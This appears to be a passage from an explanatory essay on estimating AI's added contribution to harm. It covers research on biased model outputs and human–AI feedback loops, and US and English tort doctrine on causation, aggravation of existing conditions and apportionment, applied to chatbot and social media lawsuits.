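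| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |
| Gap | 16 points | 15 points |

AI improved care for both patients and left the gap almost unchanged. But with only 25 physicians in each group, the trial could easily have missed a change of several points in the gap. It also gave physicians prepared advice on the first two questions, so it could not test whether a model would respond differently to each patient on those questions.

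Tests of models alone cover far more cases. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background. The models sometimes changed their recommendations when only the background differed. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test, which found no improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. To estimate what these models would add, researchers also need to know how much physicians' decisions vary across the same versions.

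### How biased output changes people

The calculation for the invented employer treats human bias as fixed. But people who work with a biased algorithm may become more biased, and their decisions may then become training data for the next version.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the first part of this loop. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

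A new group of people then did the task with this AI. For each set of faces, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before they used the AI to 56.3% with it, and to 61.4% by the last round. They weren't simply copying the AI, because they gave these first answers before seeing its answer for the same faces.

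Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment with people in the AI's place. The final group's answers rose only slightly, from 50.6% to 51.5%. The AI therefore shifted answers about 5.5 points more than other people did.

The AI exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. It reproduced a 3-point bias when trained on otherwise accurate answers, but classified every set as sad when trained on random answers with the same bias. Inconsistent hiring records could likewise produce a more biased algorithm than consistent records with the same average gap.

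Another of their experiments used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that produced pictures of white men 85% of the time when asked for financial managers. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4% of trials before seeing these pictures and 38.2% afterward. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%, so the pictures added about 7 percentage points relative to the control. It is not known how long such effects last.

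A one-time comparison can miss this kind of harm. Suppose a year of working beside the algorithm raises the invented employer's human gap from 6 points to 7. The overall gap is then 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4 points, so AI has added 1.4 points to the original 6. A researcher who measures only at the end of the year would find a human gap of 7 and an algorithmic gap of 8, and calculate that AI adds only 0.4 × (8 − 7) = 0.4 points. If the human gap had reached 8, the researcher would conclude that AI adds nothing, when it had added 2 points.

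If the employer trains the next version on that year's decisions, the data will have a gap of 7.4 points instead of the 6 that people would have produced alone. A comparison made before the launch would also miss all of this. The employer could detect it by keeping some randomly chosen screeners away from the algorithm and comparing the gap in their decisions with the overall gap.

Feedback can also reduce bias. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate. At Jobindex, when recruiters looked at the AI's list and then found other candidates by hand, the ratio for those other candidates was 0.88, compared with 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list. Seeing the list may have made their own searches more equal, or recruiters may have skipped it for different kinds of jobs.

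### When the algorithm is no worse than people

If an algorithm leaves a 4-point gap, women still get fewer callbacks than equally qualified men, even if an employer points out that human screeners leave a gap of 6. An unfair rejection is just as unfair if a person might have made the same decision. Gao and colleagues argue that a screener that systematically favors any group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

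Some standards are also absolute. Kaya and Bogers describe a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that a group's selection rate is unacceptable if it is below 80% of another group's. If human screeners selected women at 60% of men's rate and an algorithm raised this to 70%, the algorithm would have reduced the disparity but still not met the standard. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Evidence that human recruiters would have treated these applicants worse would not show that the software treated them equally.

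The objection is correct, but the comparison with people is still necessary. If a regulator banned the algorithm with the 4-point gap and the employer went back to human screeners, the gap among those applicants would rise to 6 points. Correcting the algorithm would be better, though telling it to be fair may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues found that instructions against bias did not consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. Cook and Kazinnik had more success by altering the models' internal calculations, which cut the racial gap in loan terms by a third on average.

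## Proving that AI caused one person's harm

A court hearing one person's claim has to decide what would have happened to that person without the product. Population studies can establish general causation, which means that a product can cause a type of harm, but specific causation, which means that it caused this person's harm, depends on the individual. *Causation, Truth, and the Law* (2008) gives the example of a man who develops cancer after exposure to an industrial solvent. In such a case, courts typically ask whether he would have fallen ill anyway.

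American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of injury law by the judges, lawyers and law professors of the American Law Institute. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* reproduces comment c to section 28, which covers proving that a toxic substance caused a disease. Someone who blames a chatbot for her depression faces the same difficulty as someone who blames a solvent for his cancer, because both conditions also occur without the suspected cause.

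### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most cases depend on the *but-for test*. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that she would not have suffered the harm but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. The baseline is a world without that conduct, but that world may still contain the product. If a chatbot company's only fault was to leave out a safeguard, a user who would have suffered the same harm with the safeguard fails the test.

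A passenger who breaks a leg in a car crash doesn't need statistics to prove that the crash caused the injury, because nothing else is likely to explain it. Specific causation, meaning that something caused a particular person's harm, is also easy to prove when a disease has only one known cause. It is harder to prove for depression, which has many known causes.

General and specific causation are ways of organizing the evidence, and a plaintiff does not always have to prove them separately. Under the Restatement, a court can accept a claim without group studies if other evidence is strong enough. For example, symptoms might begin soon after exposure, stop when the exposure ends and return when it resumes, while doctors rule out other causes and can explain how the exposure causes the harm.

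Courts have changed how much scientific evidence they require. Until the early 1980s, a qualified expert's opinion was enough. After lawsuits over the herbicide Agent Orange and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, some judges began to examine the underlying studies, and one court required epidemiological studies with statistically significant results in every case. The Restatement rejects that requirement, partly because good studies can take years. A company may replace an AI model before anyone has finished studying it, so requiring such studies would defeat many AI claims regardless of their merits.

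The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. The Restatement gives the example of a laboratory worker exposed to two chemicals, each of which multiplies the risk of a disease by ten. If the chemicals act on the body in the same way, each manufacturer could argue that the other's chemical would have made her ill anyway, but the Restatement treats both chemicals as causes. If they act differently and probably only one made her ill, but she can't show which, each manufacturer has to prove that its chemical didn't. A court could treat two interchangeable chatbots similarly.

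California juries use the *substantial-factor test*. They decide whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way, even if it wasn't the only cause. The test usually gives the same result as the but-for test, but it also allows a jury to find causation when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm.

### The doubling rule

The attributable fraction among the exposed, (RR − 1) ÷ RR, is also the chance that a case picked at random from the exposed group is one that the exposure added. It rises with the relative risk:

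| Relative risk (RR) | Fraction |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.6 | 38% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 20 | 95% |

The fraction passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2. A civil plaintiff has to show only that causation is more likely than not, so some courts concluded that a doubled risk proves specific causation. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a legal blog post, quotes an early example from 1982, *Cook v. United States*. A federal court in California considered whether the swine flu vaccine had caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The court held that if vaccinated people had more than twice the risk of unvaccinated people, a given case was more likely than not due to the vaccine.

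Under the Restatement, a plaintiff can use this reasoning to get her case to a jury if the studies found a genuine causal effect and measured it reasonably well, and if she resembles the people in them. The Restatement does not accept that a plaintiff must lose if the relative risk is below 2, and calls a doubling requirement "usually inappropriate".

This requirement would defeat most claims about harms that are common without AI. In the invented town described earlier, companion chatbots multiplied the risk of depression by 1.2 among all users and by 1.6 among heavy users. The shares of cases attributable to the chatbots are therefore 17% and 38%, so no user could win on these figures, even though the chatbots added 750 cases.

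### Why the fraction is only a minimum

In another invented population, 14 exposed people fall ill over ten years, and 10 of them would have fallen ill in that time anyway. The relative risk is 1.4 and the fraction is 4 ÷ 14 = 29%. The exposure may also have made some of the other ten people ill sooner. Höfler notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later.

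The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins drew this distinction in 1988. They separated the excess cases from all the cases to which an exposure contributed:

- excess fraction = A₂ ÷ A
- probability of causation = (A₁ + A₂) ÷ A

A is the number of cases among the exposed. A₂ is the number of those cases that would not have occurred during the study without the exposure, and A₁ is the number that would have occurred during the study, but later. The probability of causation is 29% if the exposure hastened none of the other ten cases, 57% if it hastened four, and 100% if it hastened all ten. The totals at the end of the study are 14 and 10 in all three scenarios, so we can't tell from them which is correct. Höfler calls it a common fallacy to treat the excess fraction as the probability of causation, and says that estimating A₁ requires a biological model of how the disease progresses,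 which researchers rarely have.

Death is the extreme example because everyone eventually dies. Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, imagines pairs of identical twins in which only one twin is exposed, and that twin always dies a few years before the other. The relative risk of death over a whole lifetime is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, yet the exposure contributed to every exposed twin's death.

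Likewise, a court that used the invented town's five-year figure of 2% would find less causation than one that used its one-year figure of 6.5%, although the chatbot had harmed the same people in both cases.

Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) answers that researchers can detect earlier onset by calculating the relative risk separately for different periods after exposure. This does help. Suppose the 14 cases and the 10 expected ones occur at these times:

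| Period | Actual cases | Expected without exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 12 | 4 |
| Years 6–10 | 2 | 6 |

At least eight of the 12 early cases would not have happened so soon without the exposure, so the minimum for someone who fell ill in the first five years rises from 29% to 67%. But the exposure may also have hastened the other four early cases by a year or two, which the table can't show. The table's minimum for the two late cases is zero. Researchers could use shorter periods, but each would contain fewer cases and give a less reliable estimate.

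Tortini also argues that the burden of proof stays with whoever relies on the evidence. This is correct, since the possibility of earlier onset doesn't prove that it occurred. Consistent with this, the philosopher Broadbent (2015) argues in *Epidemiological evidence in law* that if the relative risk is below 2, the statistics alone don't show whether causation is more likely than not. What a judge should do next depends on whether 29% is the probability of causation or only a minimum. The plaintiff's claim is probably false if 29% is the probability, but if it is a minimum, she hasn't yet proved her claim and could still do so with other evidence.

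Broadbent gives another reason the fraction is only a minimum. Smoking might cause a person's lung cancer even though his genes would have caused it if he had not smoked. Smoking would then fail the but-for test unless it also made the cancer start earlier, but it might count as a cause under the rule for two causes that are each enough to produce the harm.

### Bounds on the probability

An exposure can also prevent some cases while causing others. If it prevented three of the ten expected cases and caused seven new ones, the total would still be 14, but half of the cases would be due to the exposure. In 2000 the computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published limits on how far this could change the answer. When the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable, the limits are:

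- lower limit = 1 − 1 ÷ RR, or zero if that is negative
- upper limit = (1 − risk among the unexposed) ÷ risk among the exposed, or 100% if that is greater

These limits are for the probability that a case would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. If the 14 and 10 cases are each out of 1,000 people, the lower limit is 29% and the upper limit is 100%. If the exposure never prevents the disease, the probability equals the lower limit of 29%, but this still leaves out cases that the exposure only hastened.

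Tian and Pearl showed that combining a randomized trial with records of people's own choices can narrow the range. In their hypothetical lawsuit over a drug, 16 of 1,000 people die when assigned to take it and 14 of 1,000 die when assigned not to. The trial alone gives a lower limit of 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 people who choose the drug die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who don't.

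The trial's results imply that 28 of the 2,000 people outside it would have died if none of them had taken the drug. The 28 people who avoided the drug and died make up that whole number, so both people who took the drug and died would have survived without it. The probability of causation is therefore 100%.

The calculation treats all the rates as exact, but two deaths and a difference of 16 to 14 are too little data to justify that. A verdict would need far more. AI companies are well placed to supply both kinds of data, since they can assign users at random to different versions of a product and also record what users choose for themselves.

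### Evidence about the plaintiff

A group average can be wrong for a particular person. The Restatement compares the plaintiff with the people in the study on dose, exposure to other possible causes, age, sex and general health. In the invented town, a lawyer for a heavy user should start from the 38% for heavy users, because the 17% for all users includes many people who barely used the chatbot.

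Ruling out other known causes can raise the probability further. Courts often call this "differential diagnosis", although the Restatement prefers "differential etiology", because the doctor already knows the illness and is looking for its cause. Suppose that, in the population with 14 cases, bereavement caused seven of the ten expected cases, and all four additional cases were among people who had not been bereaved. A plaintiff who was not bereaved belongs to a group with seven cases, four of them due to the exposure, so her minimum probability rises from 29% to 57%. If bereavement caused only two of the ten expected cases, it would rise to 33%. The method therefore works best when researchers know what causes most cases of a disease. For depression, they often can't identify the cause of a given case with any confidence.

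A person's existing vulnerability does not necessarily weaken their claim that AI harmed them. The Restatement gives the example of Brett, a smoker who worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. Asbestos multiplies the risk by 5, smoking by 12, and the two together by 60. Without asbestos, his risk would have been 12 times the baseline instead of 60, so at least 80% of cancers among people like him would not have occurred without it. Likewise, at least 92% would not have occurred without smoking. A jury can find that both were causes. If a chatbot tripled the risk among lonely people and left everyone else's unchanged, a lonely user would have a stronger case than the average for all users suggests. Her loneliness would also be a cause, but that would not rule out the chatbot as one.

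Chatbots can leave a much better record of exposure than chemicals do. Logs may show how long a person used one, what it told them, and whether their messages grew more desperate before or after its replies. But they can't show how the person would have felt without the chatbot, so a court would also need evidence such as medical history and accounts from people who knew them.

### The California social media cases

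In *Social Media Cases* (2025), the Superior Court of California considered expert evidence about products that use recommendation algorithms. Young users and their parents had sued the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that features such as endless scrolling, notifications and personalized feeds led to compulsive use and damaged young people's mental health. The companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' general-causation experts. She ruled on their objections in September 2025, before a jury reached a verdict in the case of a plaintiff known as K.G.M.

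| Expert | Ruling | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lotte Rubaek, clinical psychologist | Excluded | Had no reliable method for linking design features to self-harm, eating disorders or suicide |
| Arturo Bejar, former Meta engineer | Limited | May say that features encourage excessive use, but not that use causes mental illness |
| Gary Goldfield, senior scientist | Limited | May not say what the companies knew or should have known |
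| Kara Bagot, psychiatrist | Limited | May not give opinions on the companies' intent or knowledge |
| Drew Cingel, Anna Lembke, Dimitri Christakis, Ramin Mojtabai, Eva Telzer and Jean Twenge | Admitted | The companies' objections were matters for cross-examination |

The companies challenged the eleventh expert, Stuart Murray, only in a joint motion against the whole group, and the ruling contains no separate decision on him.

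Rubaek treats young people who harm themselves, and Meta had appointed her to an advisory panel on suicide. Kuhl accepted that she could assess the causes of an individual patient's injuries. But Rubaek had not thoroughly studied the research on design features, so her clinical experience gave her no sound basis for a claim about young people in general. An expert can therefore be qualified to testify about specific causation but not general causation.

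Kuhl admitted most of the others because a California judge may exclude only expert opinions that are clearly invalid or unreliable, and choosing between competing scientists is the jury's job. She relied heavily on *Garner v. BNSF Railway*, a 2024 appeal about a railway worker who died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after years of exposure to diesel exhaust. One expert in that case estimated that such exposure would cause 2,864 to 3,875 additional cancers per million people, and concluded that it was more likely than not a cause of the man's lymphoma. The trial judge excluded the expert because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert may draw a conclusion from several kinds of evidence even if no single study states it.

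An expert who is allowed to testify is still far from proving causation. Suppose that 20,000 people per million would develop the lymphoma without any diesel exhaust. Even if all 3,875 additional cancers were lymphomas, the relative risk would be 1.19 and the excess fraction 16%. The expert would need more than this figure to persuade a jury that the exhaust probably caused one man's illness.

The figures for social media are similar. Christakis, a pediatrician, cited a federal survey of high school students in which frequent social media users had a 35% higher risk of persistent sadness, a 21% higher risk of seriously considering suicide and a 16% higher risk of planning it. If social media caused all these differences, the excess fractions would be 26%, 17% and 14%. Christakis acknowledged that sadness might also lead to social media use, in which case the true fractions could be lower.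 Kuhl treated this as a matter for cross-examination.

Kuhl contrasted these experts with one in an earlier California case over diabetes drugs. That expert relied on one trial that unexpectedly found more hospital admissions for heart failure, admitted that the finding might be due to chance, and did not consider studies that found no such link. The social media experts had mostly reviewed many studies of different kinds. The companies could cite a National Academies report that found too little evidence of harm at the population level, but Kuhl held that experts may disagree with such a report if their method is sound.

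The companies also objected that the experts grouped together different platforms and different mental health problems. Christakis replied that health officials warn people about cigarettes without testing every brand. Kuhl found no evidence that the platforms were too different to study together, and held that the objection concerned whether the plaintiffs had enough evidence to win, a separate issue. The comparison with cigarettes is reasonable where platforms share a feature such as endless scrolling, but it would be harder to defend for chatbots, which can differ greatly in how they respond to someone who mentions suicide.

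### Separating design from content

The companies argued mainly from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. They said the experts had to separate the harm caused by design features from the harm caused by posts and videos, and had failed to.

Kuhl rejected this demand. Under her earlier rulings, a company can be liable if its negligent design was a substantial factor in the harm, even if the harm also required other people's posts. An empty endless feed would harm nobody, so if companies could avoid liability by showing that the harm required content, no claim about a feed's design could succeed. The earlier house fire similarly required both a gas leak and a broken alarm.

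Kuhl also held that the companies were asking too much of general-causation experts, who only have to show that the design can cause harm. If jurors find that the design harmed a particular plaintiff, they must leave out any damages for harm caused by publishing content. She compared this to the case of a wrongly dismissed employee who becomes depressed while going through a divorce. Jurors often have to divide damages in this way, though she accepted that it might not be easy here.

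Kuhl's reading of the science is less convincing. Many of the studies measured how much young people used social media regardless of what they saw, and she thought this tended to suggest that the design was responsible. But a study that doesn't record content can't distinguish the effects of content from those of design. If most teenagers' feeds contained pictures of unrealistically thin people, any harm from those pictures would appear in the study as harm from social media use.

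Bagot said in her deposition that she could not name a study in which people saw the same posts with different features. Researchers could run one by showing everyone the same posts and removing the endless scroll or the count of likes for half the participants. They could not test a recommendation algorithm this way, because it works by changing which posts people see. To test an algorithm, they would need to compare people's outcomes under different algorithms and accept that part of any effect comes through content.

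A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so a plaintiff may not have to separate the effects of the product's design from those of other people's content. She would still have to show that the replies caused her harm, rather than something else in her life.

### Whether statistics can prove an individual case

South Korea's Supreme Court took a strict view in a case brought by smokers with lung cancer. It distinguished "specific" diseases, which have one clear cause, from "non-specific" diseases, which have many. It held that a statistical link between smoking and a non-specific disease such as lung cancer shows that smoking raises the risk, but does not necessarily show that smoking caused the disease in a person who may have been exposed to other risks.

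Broadbent replies that the court confused probability with certainty. If smokers are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, only about one in 20 smokers with the disease would have developed it without smoking. The probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's lung cancer is therefore at least 95%, and a civil court normally requires only that it exceed 50%. He also rejects the court's distinction between diseases. If someone drinks dirty water and dies of fever and diarrhea without being tested for cholera, a court faces the same uncertainty as it does with a smoker who has lung cancer.

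The court's side has a better argument than the one Broadbent answers, which is that the 95% describes a group and every plaintiff belongs to many groups. A teenager might use chatbots heavily, be lonely and have a family history of depression, and the relative risk could be below 2 in one of these groups and above 2 in another. Statistics alone don't determine which group a court should use. Vineis and Kriebel go further, writing that smoking undoubtedly caused the lung cancer epidemic but that we can't attribute any single case to it. That is true if attributing a case requires certainty. Broadbent's estimate requires only that nothing is known to make the plaintiff atypical, and he would weigh it alongside any other evidence.

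Even Broadbent concludes, in his earlier paper *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* (2011), that statistical approaches based on increased risk are a last resort. He also argues that a relative risk above 2 is necessary for causation only under restrictive biological assumptions.

A strict doubling requirement can also produce odd results across many cases. Suppose 100 people sue over a product that has a relative risk of 2.1 and did not hasten any illness that would have occurred anyway. The product caused about 52 of their illnesses, but all 100 people win, so the company pays for about 48 illnesses it did not cause. If the relative risk is 1.9, the company pays nothing, even though the product caused about 47 of the illnesses. Critics of statistical proof can object to the first result, and critics of a doubling requirement can object to the second.

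Some compensation systems calculate the probability that an exposure caused a claimant's illness. *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that the US National Institutes of Health first estimated such probabilities in 1985, and that South Korea has calculated them for workers' compensation cases since 2005. South Korea's Supreme Court, however, was reluctant to use statistics this way for individual smokers. To calculate similar probabilities for harm to chatbot users, a government would need reliable estimates of the risk at each level of use, and of how that risk changes when a company updates its model.

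## Compensating only for the worsening of an existing condition

A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot made her depression worse still has to show how much the company owes her. If she was already depressed when she first used it, the aggravation rule applies, and the company pays only for the worsening. NMOneSource's *Aggravation of preexisting condition* allows New Mexico jurors to award damages "only for the aggravation itself".

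A companion rule covers people who are easier to injure than most. A defendant has to accept the injured person's vulnerability, so the company can't pay less on the grounds that a more resilient user would have coped. Lawyers call this the eggshell plaintiff rule, after an imaginary victim with a skull as thin as an eggshell.

### Calculating the worsening

In an invented example, depression costs a self-employed designer $40,000 a year in lost work and treatment. After she starts confiding in a chatbot, her losses rise to $100,000 a year. Her marriage is also ending, and her losses would have reached $55,000 even without the chatbot company's wrongful conduct.

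- compensable worsening = $100,000 − $55,000 = $45,000

This is excess harm, calculated for one person. Subtracting her earlier losses of $40,000 from her total of $100,000 would give $60,000, and the company would pay $15,000 for the effects of the divorce. A before-and-after comparison can also understate what the company owes. If she had been recovering and her losses would otherwise have fallen to $25,000, the company would owe $75,000, although her losses rose by only $60,000.

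The New Mexico instruction doesn't mention that a condition might have worsened anyway. Minnesota's rule is clearer on this point. The state's Supreme Court restated in *Rowe v. Munye* (2005) that a plaintiff can recover only for the injury "over and above" what would normally have followed from her condition without the defendant's negligence.

The losses expected without the chatbot can also change from year to year. Suppose the designer actually loses $100,000 a year for three years, but without the chatbot would have lost $55,000, then $70,000, then $100,000. The company owes $45,000 for the first year, $30,000 for the second and nothing for the third, a total of $75,000. Jurors who assumed that the first year's worsening would continue would award $135,000. An award for future losses therefore depends on a forecast of how the illness would have progressed without the chatbot, which is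 hard to make for an illness that comes and goes.

If the company's only fault was leaving out a safeguard, and the designer would have lost $80,000 a year even with that safeguard, only the additional $20,000 is compensable.

### Active and dormant conditions

New Jersey's instruction, in New Jersey Courts' *Aggravation of the Preexisting Disability* (1997), has different rules for conditions that were causing symptoms and conditions that were not:

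| Condition before the accident | What the defendant pays for |
|---|---|
| An illness or injury that was causing symptoms | Only the worsening |
| An illness or injury that was causing no symptoms, but combined with the new injury | All of the resulting harm |
| A hidden weakness that made the person more susceptible | All of the resulting harm |

New Mexico's instruction has no separate rule for dormant conditions. According to a note for judges, the instruction is proper when the plaintiff was already suffering from the condition and the evidence proves the extent of the aggravation.

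Suppose the designer had been free of depression for years, with no losses, until the chatbot brought it back. In New Jersey she could recover the full $100,000. That is the right amount if she would otherwise have stayed well. But if the divorce would have caused a relapse costing $55,000 anyway, the worsening is still only $45,000. New Jersey's instruction doesn't cover this case, and jurors who read that she may recover for the "full extent of the damages" might award all $100,000.

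Both rules compare the plaintiff with herself in a world without the wrongful conduct, although a vulnerable plaintiff may recover everything and a plaintiff with an active illness only part. The eggshell rule forbids comparing her with someone healthier. New Jersey jurors must not speculate that a person without the weakness would have suffered less, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025) requires full compensation even if a healthy person would not have suffered a similar injury. The company therefore owes the designer $45,000 even if the same chatbot would have cost a user with no history of depression only $5,000.

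Both rules can apply to one person, such as someone whose active illness gets much worse because she is unusually vulnerable. Iowa's Supreme Court has allowed a judge to give jurors both instructions in such a case, provided that the judge explains how the instructions relate.

It can be hard to decide whether an illness was active. Cheryl Rowe, the plaintiff in the Minnesota case, had a long history of neck and back pain. She testified that she had "felt really great" for a couple of weeks before her car accident, but she had seen her chiropractor a few days before it. The majority treated her condition as active, while the dissenting judge thought her earlier problems had resolved. Depression and bipolar disorder raise the same difficulty, because a person may be well between episodes or well only because of medication. In New Jersey, the answer could determine whether a company pays for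 all the harm or only part of it.

### Who has to divide the harm

Mohamed Munye drove into the back of Rowe's car in November 1999. Rowe had been receiving chiropractic treatment on and off for about 20 years. Her chiropractor testified that the accident had injured her permanently, while a neurologist testifying for Munye thought it might have temporarily worsened her condition. Rowe asked for $79,000. The trial judge told the jurors that if they couldn't separate the damages due to the accident from those due to her earlier condition, Munye was liable for all of them. They awarded her $24,500.

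The Minnesota Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong and upheld an order for a new trial on damages. In a case with one defendant, the plaintiff has to prove how much worse the defendant made her condition. If the evidence is confusing, the jurors should divide the harm roughly. The majority reasoned that Munye should pay only for the harm he caused, and that Rowe knew more than he did about her earlier health.

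Justice Meyer objected that a plaintiff would get nothing if the jurors couldn't even roughly divide the harm. Her dissent lists decisions from 14 states, including Colorado, Ohio and Washington, that make the defendant pay for the whole harm in this situation. She found that only Iowa and Maryland followed Minnesota's approach. The majority answered that she had overstated her support. Alaska's court, for example, would make a defendant pay for everything only when necessary to prevent a "compelling injustice".

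Suppose jurors are sure that the chatbot worsened the designer's depression, but can't say how much of her $100,000 loss it caused. The rules described in *Rowe* lead to different awards:

| If the jurors can't divide the harm precisely | State | Award |
|---|---|---|
| They make a rough division, and the plaintiff bears the burden of proof | Minnesota | Their rough estimate, or possibly nothing |
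| They try a rough division, then use equal shares | Hawaii | $50,000, if there are two causes and the rough division fails |
| The defendant pays for everything if division is impossible | Colorado | $100,000 |

Colorado's rule protects a plaintiff who, through no fault of her own, can't separate the worsening from her earlier illness, but it can also reward vague evidence. Jurors who believe the worsening cost between $30,000 and $60,000 can choose a figure in that range, while jurors who have no idea must award the full $100,000. One federal appeals court reduced this problem by requiring the plaintiff to prove that the harm can't be divided. Minnesota's rule avoids the jump to full damages, but the rough estimate may be little better than a guess.

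The majority's argument about information is weaker when the defendant is an AI company. The designer knows her medical history better than the company does, but the company may be the only one that knows how different versions of its chatbot affected users. New Jersey normally puts the burden on the plaintiff, but shifts it when defendants have "vastly greater access" to crucial evidence. A chatbot user could argue that this exception applies to her.

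New Jersey also shifts the burden in medical malpractice cases, and one of its courts has done so in a suit against a car manufacturer over crashworthiness, or how well a car protects people in a crash. The manufacturer may not have caused the crash, but its design may have made the injuries worse. A chatbot company accused of worsening someone's existing depression is in a similar position, though no rule requires courts to treat the two alike.

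The burden can also shift when several wrongdoers together cause one injury. In a 1970 case about a highway pile-up, Minnesota's Supreme Court held each negligent driver liable for the whole injury unless the driver could show how to divide it. If two chatbot companies had both harmed the designer, they might likewise have to show how to divide the harm between them. She would probably still have to separate that harm from her earlier depression. However, the same court once required a landlord to make this kind of separation when a child with lead poisoning had lived in several contaminated homes.

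### Divisible and indivisible diseases in English law

English courts distinguish between divisible and indivisible diseases, as Lee (2025) explains in *Forever Chemicals and Tort Law*. A disease is divisible if every additional exposure makes it worse, as with pneumoconiosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling dust. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw*, a worker had inhaled some dust because of his employer's negligence and some that was nobody's fault. The court held the employer liable because the dust from its negligence had materially contributed to the disease. Later cases established that an employer pays for a divisible disease only in proportion to its contribution.

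An indivisible disease is one that a person either has or doesn't have. In *Holmes v Poeton*, a worker blamed an industrial solvent for his Parkinson's disease. The Court of Appeal confirmed that a defendant who materially contributes to an indivisible disease is liable for all of it, and cited an earlier judge's example of a 5% contribution. The worker still lost, because the evidence that the solvent could cause Parkinson's was too weak.

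The classification can therefore matter more than the size of the contribution. A company that contributed 5% of a £100,000 harm would owe £5,000 if the harm was divisible and £100,000 if it was not, though it could seek contributions from other wrongdoers. A death is indivisible, but a court might treat depression as divisible because it varies in severity. The court would still need a way to measure each cause's contribution. It can compare amounts of dust, but hours with a chatbot and months of grief have no common unit.

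Sometimes a claimant can't prove that a particular defendant contributed to the disease. In *Fairchild*, several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Nobody could determine whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable if its negligence had materially increased the risk. In *Barker*, the court later limited each employer's damages to its share of the risk. Parliament removed this limit for mesothelioma, but it still applies to other diseases covered by the *Fairchild* rule.

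People with depression would probably find this rule hard to use. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann said it would not cover a lung cancer that might have come from either asbestos or smoking. Lee notes that a later case applied it to a smoker, but the defendants in that case had already accepted that asbestos caused the cancer. Depression has many possible causes that work in different ways, so a chatbot user's claim would be closer to Lord Hoffmann's example.

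### Market-share liability

Some American courts divide damages among companies according to their sales. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. She alleged that it had given her cancer, but she couldn't identify which of many manufacturers had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each would owe a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made those pills.

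If three companies had 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, they would pay $22,500, $13,500 and $9,000 of the designer's $45,000. The rule divides the worsening among companies only after someone has calculated it, so it doesn't help us separate AI's contribution from the divorce's.

Most chatbot users don't need market-share liability, because they know which product they used. It better suits a fraud victim who was deceived by a cloned voice that several tools could have produced. But AI tools differ in how dangerous they are, whereas DES was equally dangerous whichever company made it. A tool with weak safeguards might have 10% of the market and produce half of the fraudulent recordings. Dividing damages by the risk each tool created, as in *Barker*, would then be fairer than dividing them by sales, but the risk is harder to estimate.

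### K.G.M. v. Meta

The earlier condition was central to the first social media addiction case to reach an American jury. The plaintiff, K.G.M., is a 20-year-old Californian who said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that she testified to developing depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snapchat, also defendants, settled before the trial.

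The companies blamed K.G.M.'s problems on other parts of her life. They pointed to medical records indicating emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that her therapist had not recorded social media as a factor. A psychiatrist who had treated her years earlier attributed her struggles mainly to family conflict, according to the Daily Journal's *Social media addiction trial nears close as psychiatrist cites family conflict* (2026).

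According to California Insider's *Jury Finds Meta, Google Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial*, Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt argued in closing that the evidence did not show the plaintiff's life would have been meaningfully different without Instagram. This amounts to claiming that Instagram did not worsen her condition. If jurors believed instead that Instagram had made an already troubled child worse, the abuse would not excuse Meta, because a substantial factor in a harm need not be its only cause.

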